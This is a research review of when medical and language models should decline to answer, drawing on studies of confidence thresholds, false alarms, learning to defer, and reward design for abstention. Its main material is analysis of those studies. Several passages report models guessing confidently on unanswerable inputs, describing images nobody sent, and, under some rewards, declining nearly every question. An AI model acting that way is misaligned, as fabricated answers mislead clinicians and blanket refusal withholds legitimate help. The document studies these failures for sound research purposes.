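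Confidence can also be misleading when the image does look wrong, such as when a chest model finds lung disease in an image of a knee. Suppose an image has a 98% chance of showing a knee, a 1.9% chance of showing pneumonia and a 0.1% chance of showing a healthy chest. A model with only the labels "healthy" and "pneumonia" leaves out the knee and rescales the other two chances to 95% pneumonia and 5% healthy, which is just enough to answer if the threshold is 95%. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove that any fixed confidence threshold leads to the wrong decision in some cases like this, though they don't claim that such cases are common.

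The obvious remedy is to score the answer and the input separately. In a simulation, Franc and colleagues required a system to accept at least 70% of valid inputs and at most 20% of invalid ones. Confidence in the answer alone could not meet both limits. The validity score alone met them, with an error rate of 15.7% on the valid inputs accepted, and combining the two scores lowered this to 13.3%.

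Research on when a model should decline to answer mostly concerns two kinds of input, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes in terms of ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input could support several answers, and a novel one is unlike the training data. A misfiled X-ray that clearly shows a familiar disease is neither ambiguous nor novel.

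### Confidence on valid images

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide even when the image is valid. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Some scans came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers. The models reported whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and how confident they were.

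The researchers then tried every possible confidence threshold. On the patients' slices, none of the eight models had a threshold that kept errors to 5% of the answers given. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right.

Rescaling the confidence figures would not help, because the slices would stay in the same order. Gemma-4-12B's stated confidence mostly reflected which answer it had given. It averaged 97% for both correct and incorrect reports of a tumour, and about 90% for both correct and incorrect "no" answers.

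The results also depended on who was scanned. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on healthy volunteers without ever declining to answer, because it rarely reported a tumour in them. A hospital that tested it only on healthy people would have thought it safe, even though it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from patients.

These models were fairly small, and parts of the task may have been unfair. The reference labels drew on several types of scan, so some abnormalities may have been invisible in the one slice the model saw. In those cases, the best response would have been to ask for more images.

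*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether MedGemma-4B would decline to diagnose from 200 skin images that clearly could not support a diagnosis because the main lesion was covered. The model failed to decline in 88% of cases, usually diagnosing a common skin cancer. When told to describe the image first, it declined in 72% of cases. But the test had no negative controls, so the instruction may have made the model decline valid images too.

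Better measures of confidence exist for text questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asked models to check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions in a science test, its error rate was 27.1% with this score, compared with 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On a test of common misconceptions, the same change lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a score based on the words' total probability did better, at 37.5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that methods should be compared when they answer the same share of questions, as they do here, because a method can otherwise look more accurate just by answering fewer.

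### Who takes over

When a system declines, someone else has to handle the case, and Chow's rule ignores how well that person will do. Learning to defer trains the system to recognise cases that a person would handle better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested the idea on photographs in 100 categories. A simulated expert was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the categories, the trained system was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that relied on confidence scores. This makes sense because an unsure model can still be more accurate than a guessing expert.

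A radiologist may also be close to guessing about swapped films. The Emory radiologists caught at most a third of them without photographs, so sending a radiologist the suspect film alone would often achieve little. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, extend the method to choose both the expert and the information that expert receives, with a penalty for each. Such a system could learn that a photograph of the patient is worth the penalty, or that the technologist who took the film is a better person to ask.

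### Fifteen alarms for one misfiled film

Suppose a checker catches 95% of misfiled films (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of valid ones (its specificity). At the misfiling rate of 0.075% from *Investigation of misfiled cases in the PACS environment* (2005), it would produce the following results.

| | Films | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled | 75 | 71 |
| Valid | 99,925 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,070 |

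Only about one alarm in 15 is real. For half of them to be real, there would have to be as many false alarms as true ones. The false-alarm rate would then be

0.95 × 0.00075 ÷ 0.99925 = 0.000713

The checker would therefore need a specificity of about 99.93%, or one false alarm in every 1,400 valid films. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would add only four true alarms. Even if the checker raised no false alarms, its developers would have to test it on about 4,200 valid films to be 95% confident that it met this standard. The models in MedObvious fell far short of this standard, raising false alarms on more than a third of the clean grids.

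The same checker would be more useful for a fault that occurs more often. In the second audit at the Australian children's hospital, 1.9% of images had a missing or wrong side marker. At that rate, about 65% of the checker's alarms would be real.

Software that looks for disease has the same problem. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a study of more than 3,000 cancer patients in which an AI tool searched routine scans for blood clots in the lungs. The tool's sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity was 97.7%, but because only 1.3% of the patients had a clot, just 36 of its 104 alerts were correct.

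A checker can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the misfiling example, each alarm has a 6.7% chance of being real, which is above the 4% at which stopping became worthwhile in the pneumonia example. If a wrong answer and an unnecessary stop each do as much harm here as in that example, the system should stop at every alarm, even though 14 out of 15 are false. If each alarm takes two minutes to investigate, finding the 71 misfiled films would take about 36 hours of work per 100,000 films, and a hospital might well consider that worthwhile. This assumes that people keep investigating alarms carefully after seeing many false ones.

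### What people do with false alarms

People often dismiss alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are justified, but some have led to serious harm, including deaths.

Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

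The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect how they responded to alerts, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians were reacting to the number of unhelpful alerts rather than growing tired of a familiar message. But the researchers had no practical way to judge whether more than a million alerts were useful, so they counted repeated alerts instead. They also compared clinicians with different patients, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference in responses.

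Experiments with drivers provide more direct evidence. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm moved over more slowly at the next real warning than drivers who had received only real warnings. Two false alarms were no worse than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that false alarms made drivers less likely to use warnings, but it also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

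Radiologists who use AI have similar complaints. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed users of a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, and 22 of 65 respondents agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that hospital staff sometimes switch alarms off.

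*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers often choose low thresholds because they fear missing a critical event. A low threshold is sensible for a single alarm but can backfire over thousands. Staff who investigated every alarm from a checker with 80% sensitivity would find 60 of the 75 misfiled films, while staff who ignored half the alarms from the checker with 95% sensitivity would find about 36. Hospitals can reduce the burden by interrupting staff only for the most serious alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such tiered systems have been feasible at single hospitals.

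### More than two choices

When an input is doubtful, a system can stop completely, answer with a warning, request a new image or ask a person about the current one. The table uses the earlier example of the patient with pneumonia and a 10% chance of an invalid film. The additional costs are invented for illustration.

| Action | Assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | None | 0.109 |
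| Answer with a warning | Reading the warning costs 0.005, and the doctor ignores half of such warnings | 0.064 |
| Stop and report the fault | Fixed cost | 0.050 |
| Ask the technologist | The interruption costs 0.01, and the technologist catches four faults in five, each of which leads to a new X-ray | 0.042 |
| Request a new X-ray | The extra radiation and delay cost 0.03, and the new film is valid | 0.040 |

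A warning is easy to give, but it helps only if the reader heeds it. If doctors ignored 96% of warnings, the highest override rate that Ancker and colleagues cite, a warning would carry a loss of 0.110, slightly more than giving the answer without one. A new X-ray has the lowest loss if the patient is still in the room. If the patient has gone home and has to travel back, the loss from taking the X-ray rises from 0.03 to 0.30, and a new X-ray becomes the worst choice, with a total loss of 0.31. Asking the technologist takes time, but it can reveal that a strange film is valid and spare the patient another exposure.

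A system can also decline only part of a question. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) discusses whether software that outlines structures in medical images should refer single pixels, patches or whole images to a person. Referring single pixels preserves the most of the software's work, but it can give the reviewer scattered fragments that are impractical to check.

Letting a model ask for more information or defer doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested models on 50 synthetic patients, each presented with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence, for a total of 200 cases. Models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or refer the patient to a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 cases.

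Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With three choices, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors by referring the patient or reaching the right diagnosis, and it correctly diagnosed 15 of the patients on whom it had abstained. But it no longer gave 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. Overall, correct diagnoses fell to 78 and wrong ones only to 30, so at least 12 of the 30 errors were ones it had avoided with two choices.

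Part of the problem was that Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases in which it already had all the available evidence, though the prompt did not say that nothing was left. Its requests may also have been poorly chosen. It reached a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after receiving the evidence it requested, compared with 38.1% after receiving a randomly chosen piece, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the diagnoses it then gave, about 65% were correct with the requested evidence and 67% with the random evidence.

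## Can training teach a model to check and report?

Training can teach a model to decline questions that have no answer and to name what is missing, at least when the questions resemble those it trained on. The improvement is much smaller on unfamiliar questions, and the trained models also decline many questions that do have an answer. Most of the evidence comes from maths and factual questions, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work for X-rays and tables.

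### Ordinary training rewards guessing

After learning from a huge amount of text, a language model usually goes through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to build many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

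Reasoning training seems to make models worse at declining to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. On average, two reasoning models had a 24% lower rate of correct abstention than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even in maths and science, where reasoning training usually helps most.

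The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, but other evidence points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that it abstained less after reinforcement learning. For questions that leave out a necessary detail, the decline began earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models abstained less well than their ordinary versions, though the result came from four of the six pairs.

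Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help with images either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading vision-language models pictures of a scene and instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the instructions that named an object missing from the picture, and only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 made it decline less often.

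In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

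The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. This time it declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The smallest of the four models barely learned to decline from the 10% mixture, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable problems when they made up 30% of its training.

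Scoring can explain why standard training has this effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right is better than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way. They propose that each question should state how confident a model must be to answer, and that wrong answers should cost enough to make this worthwhile. If the required confidence is t, the penalty is

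t ÷ (1 − t)

With a 90% requirement, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This is Chow's rule expressed as exam marks.

A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but it wouldn't be enough to teach a model to check its input. "I don't know" and "this X-ray is flipped" would both score zero, although only the second lets the user know what to replace.

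### Newer models decline more

Models have improved on at least one benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge on a scale from −100 to 100, where a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. When Artificial Analysis introduced it, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 54. Greater knowledge probably explains part of the rise. The benchmark has also changed since the first version, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

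Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the benchmark (68%) but scores only 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong and declines to answer about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right and no more than 14% wrong, so it must decline more often.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has newer results for faulty questions. It tested three leading models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined, as listed on Wizwand's leaderboard pages *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ*.

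| Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths problems (UMWP) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Questions that assume something false (QAQA) | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Questions that invite a stereotyped guess (BBQ) | 84.3% | 100% | 96.1% |

None of the three models declined an answerable maths problem, but they still answered about a third of the unanswerable ones. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 53, 27 and 51 unanswerable questions, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

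### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to explain why it declines to answer. One of their questions gives a condition that determines x and then asks for x² + y, without defining y. A useful reply says that y is undefined. A reply that asks for some other detail also declines to answer, but it wouldn't help anyone fix the question.

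The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 3-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The examples showed how to reason about a question and, if it had no answer, how to decline and say what was missing. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, using the following rewards.

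| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without correctly naming the gap | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", and correctly names the gap | 1 |

Another small model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. The model being trained also earned a point for using the right format, whether it answered or declined.

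These rewards determine how sure the model should be that a question is unanswerable before it declines. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, a the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and n the chance of naming the gap if it isn't. The average rewards are

answering: (1 − u) × a

declining: u × (0.3 + 0.7n) − (1 − u)

Declining therefore pays when

u > (1 + a) ÷ (1.3 + a + 0.7n)

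If a model has a 60% chance of being right and a 50% chance of naming the gap, it should decline once it is about 71% sure that the question is unanswerable (1.6 ÷ 2.25). Without the penalty for declining an answerable question, this threshold falls to 48% (0.6 ÷ 1.25). With the penalty, the threshold is 62% for a model that always names the gap and 84% for one that never does.

Under these rewards, a model should also treat hard questions differently from faulty ones. Even if it has no chance of solving a problem, it should guess unless the problem is more than 61% likely to be unanswerable. That suits an input check, because a hard question is still valid, but it doesn't encourage the model to admit that a valid question is too difficult.

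The table shows how the finished model compares with the original and with versions that leave out part of the training.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: gap named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No worked examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
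| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The worked examples mainly improved the explanations. Without them, the model declined almost as many unanswerable questions but rarely said what was missing. Removing the penalty made the model decline more of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, as expected with a lower threshold.

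The training raised the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserved the model's ability to answer. However, the version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. Learning to decline therefore seems to have reduced the gain by about ten points.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters as Abstain-R1, did about as well without extra training when the prompt included five solved examples, one of them unanswerable. It declined 66.2% of the unanswerable questions and identified what was missing in 60.1%. It also declined fewer answerable questions than Abstain-R1 did (15.0%). Special training may therefore be most useful when a developer needs a small, cheap model.

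### Rewards tied to ability

A fixed reward for declining can teach a model to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search Wikipedia and answer questions from what it found. When they skipped the initial supervised training, a reward of 0.05 for declining led the model to decline 99.9% of the questions. Its early answers were probably wrong so often that the guaranteed 0.05 was more than the average reward for answering. Once the model declined everything, the training had no better response to reinforce.

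Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove that standard reinforcement learning has a general weakness of this kind. As a model becomes almost certain to respond in one way, the training signal that could change its behaviour shrinks towards zero. Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

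where c is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the model more cautious. The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so a model that always gives up still receives a strong signal to try.

On problems from a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. Users select one of five levels of caution with an instruction in the prompt, so they can adjust the model without retraining it. That could be useful for input checks, because stopping is less disruptive when someone can easily supply a new input.

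Zhang and colleagues instead made the reward for declining depend on the question. They first estimated how often an earlier version of the model answered each question correctly. If it succeeded with probability p, counted as at least 5%, the basic reward for declining was

1 − p<sup>γ</sup>

The setting γ controls how readily the model attempts an answer, and 0.2 worked best. If p is 5%, declining earns a reward of 0.45 while an attempt earns 0.05 on average, so the model should decline. If p is 50%, declining earns only 0.13, so the model should answer. The two options are equal at about 25%. The method also reduces the reward if the model declines too often overall.

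The trained model gave slightly fewer correct answers (52.9%) than a model that had the same supervised start but received no reward for declining (55.2%). Wrong answers fell much more, from 43.6% to 27.9%, because the trained model declined 19.2% of the questions instead of 1.2%.

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, dealt with the opposite problem, a model that declines to answer so rarely that training has few chances to reward it for declining. They used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer, their method kept the reasoning but replaced the answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried. The wrong answer scored −1 and the admission scored 0, so the model could learn from the difference in score.

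Before training, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer instead of admitting failure in 65.5% of the puzzles it didn't solve. The training reduced this rate to 7.0%. The rate was 99% when the training used the same scores but not the added admissions. On Sudoku, which the model hadn't practised, the training reduced the rate from 89.4% to 43.0% and barely affected the share of puzzles solved. A version trained only by supervised fine-tuning gave up on 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

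Both methods mainly teach a model to recognise when a problem is too hard, which is different from recognising a faulty input. In an example from Guan and colleagues, the model reports that it found no way to make 151 from eight numbers, although a solution exists. But a misfiled X-ray can clearly show pneumonia, and a reward tied to ability would then encourage the model to answer.

Results on AbstentionBench also suggest that basing the reward for declining on the model's ability adds little for faulty questions. Pan and colleagues adjusted that reward according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeeded. This beat a fixed reward on only 17 of the benchmark's 31 question sets, and they trained each version only once.

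Adding corrected responses may be easier to adapt to input checks. Developers who insert a fault into an input know what a good report of it would include. Whenever the model misses the fault, they could add a version of its response that reports the fault and score that version higher than the original.

### Making faulty X-rays and tables

Hospital archives contain few X-rays with a report of what was wrong with the image, so developers would probably have to create many of their own examples. They could take a valid film and mirror it, cut off the bottom of the lungs, change its label or swap it for another patient's film. Programs can insert faults in some rows of a table, as RADAR's do. Developers would then pair each altered input with a target response that names the fault and explains what is needed to answer the question.

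Each altered example needs a matching clean one. If every training example had a fault, the model could earn full marks by always objecting. Using the same film in both versions also prevents the model from associating faults with a particular disease or hospital.

Even with clean examples, a model may learn to recognise how developers made the fault instead of the fault itself. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this when they used OpenAI's o3-mini to make maths problems unanswerable. Changes such as turning "2:15 o'clock" into "25:15 o'clock" would make the fault too easy to spot, so they let o3-mini choose which kind of change to make, or refuse to change a problem at all. The table lists similar risks for images and tables, with possible remedies.

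| Inserted fault | What the model might learn instead | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored chest X-ray | Letters on the side marker are backwards | Include mirrored films with a readable marker |
| Heart on the wrong side after mirroring | Any heart on the right is an error | Include valid films of patients with dextrocardia |
| Another patient's film | The film comes from a different machine | Swap films from the same machine |
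| Cropped lungs | The image has an unusual shape | Crop clean films too, without removing any lung |
| Miles changed to kilometres | Converted numbers have more decimal places | Round all distances in the same way |

Developers can also mislabel the examples. Two of the researchers reviewed samples of the altered maths problems and found that about 87% of those altered by o3-mini were unanswerable, compared with 67% of those altered by GPT-4o. At o3-mini's rate, about one in eight of the training problems labelled unanswerable had an answer, and the model lost its reward if it found the answer. Labels for mirrored X-rays should be more reliable, if the originals were the right way round.

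A model can't detect some inserted faults because the input contains no evidence of them. Suppose developers swap half of the films in a training set but don't supply the patients' earlier films or any other clue. The model can't distinguish the swapped films from the valid ones, so each has a 50% chance of being wrong. With Abstain-R1's rewards and the same assumptions as before, the model earns the most reward on average by answering for every film, because 50% is below the 71% threshold for objecting. Without the penalty, it earns the most by objecting to every film, including the valid half. Training on such examples could therefore teach false alarms, so developers should include the evidence that a competent checker would need.

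The share of faulty examples in training also matters. If 30% of inputs are faulty, evidence about six times as likely with a faulty input as with a valid one is enough to reach the 71% threshold. If only 75 in 100,000 are faulty, the evidence has to be about 3,300 times as likely. A model trained at the first rate could raise far too many false alarms at the second. Developers would therefore need to test the model at a realistic rate after training and adjust its threshold.

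### Faults that were not in the training

Abstain-R1 improved much less on questions unlike those it had trained on. On the main test, which came from the same datasets as the worked examples, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose by 58.7 percentage points. On two unseen benchmarks, the gains were 10.1 and 9.1 points. The original model already declined 82.3% of the unanswerable questions on one of these benchmarks, which left limited room for improvement. On the other, Abstain-R1 still declined only 40.1%.

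Shi and colleagues report better transfer. After training on maths problems, 10% of them unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after standard training. But the test contained no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites another study that found only limited transfer from training models to abstain with reinforcement learning.

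The closest evidence that training can teach a model to check its input comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on requests with missing content. GPT-5 was more honest than its predecessor about missing charts, but in the Stanford tests it still described images that nobody had sent.

None of these experiments trained a model on one kind of image fault and tested it on another, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to report flipped X-rays would also report cropped ones. The tendency to mention a problem might transfer more easily than the ability to detect it. A model whose reasoning already mentions an image fault only has to include it in the answer, whereas a model that can't recognise an MRI artefact probably needs to see examples.

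### Experts' steps and checklists

Abstain-R1's worked examples, which a model wrote, show that imitating written checks can help. Recording experts' checks might work better for X-rays, because experts know which details to compare. A hospital could ask radiologists to fill in a short form before reading each film, recording the patient's identity, the side marker, the position of the heart and anything that looks wrong. Interviewers could then ask the radiologists how they dealt with the suspicious films, since experts leave out many steps when they explain their work unprompted.

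Most of these forms would record no problems, so a model could learn to write "side marker correct" every time without checking the marker and would nearly always be right. To prevent this, developers could include altered films in the training data and score each line of the form separately.

A checklist in the prompt costs much less than training, and staff can change it when they discover a new fault. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without a significant rise in unnecessary abstentions. With solved examples in its prompt, the small model later trained into Abstain-R1 declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but it also declined 23.2% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%.

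But prompts have less effect when the model can't judge the problem well. Guan and colleagues told five models to say when a number puzzle was too hard for them, and on the hardest puzzles this prevented fewer than a fifth of the failed attempts. One model, gpt-oss-120b, never gave up even with the instruction. RADAR's prompt listed all the kinds of fault in its tables, but models still gave many wrong answers.

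A separate checking step can work better than a longer prompt. *Solving versus Verifying* used a second request that asked a model only to look for contradictions in tax questions. If the model found one, the system discarded the answer and abstained. The system abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory questions, and its accuracy on sound questions fell by at most 5.1 points.

Liu and colleagues instead used a probe to monitor a model's internal activity as it reasoned about a maths problem. When the probe indicated that the problem was unanswerable, the system prompted the model to abstain. The original prompt already included an instruction to say if information was missing. With the probe, one small model declined 60.9% of unanswerable problems, up from 16.9%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point.
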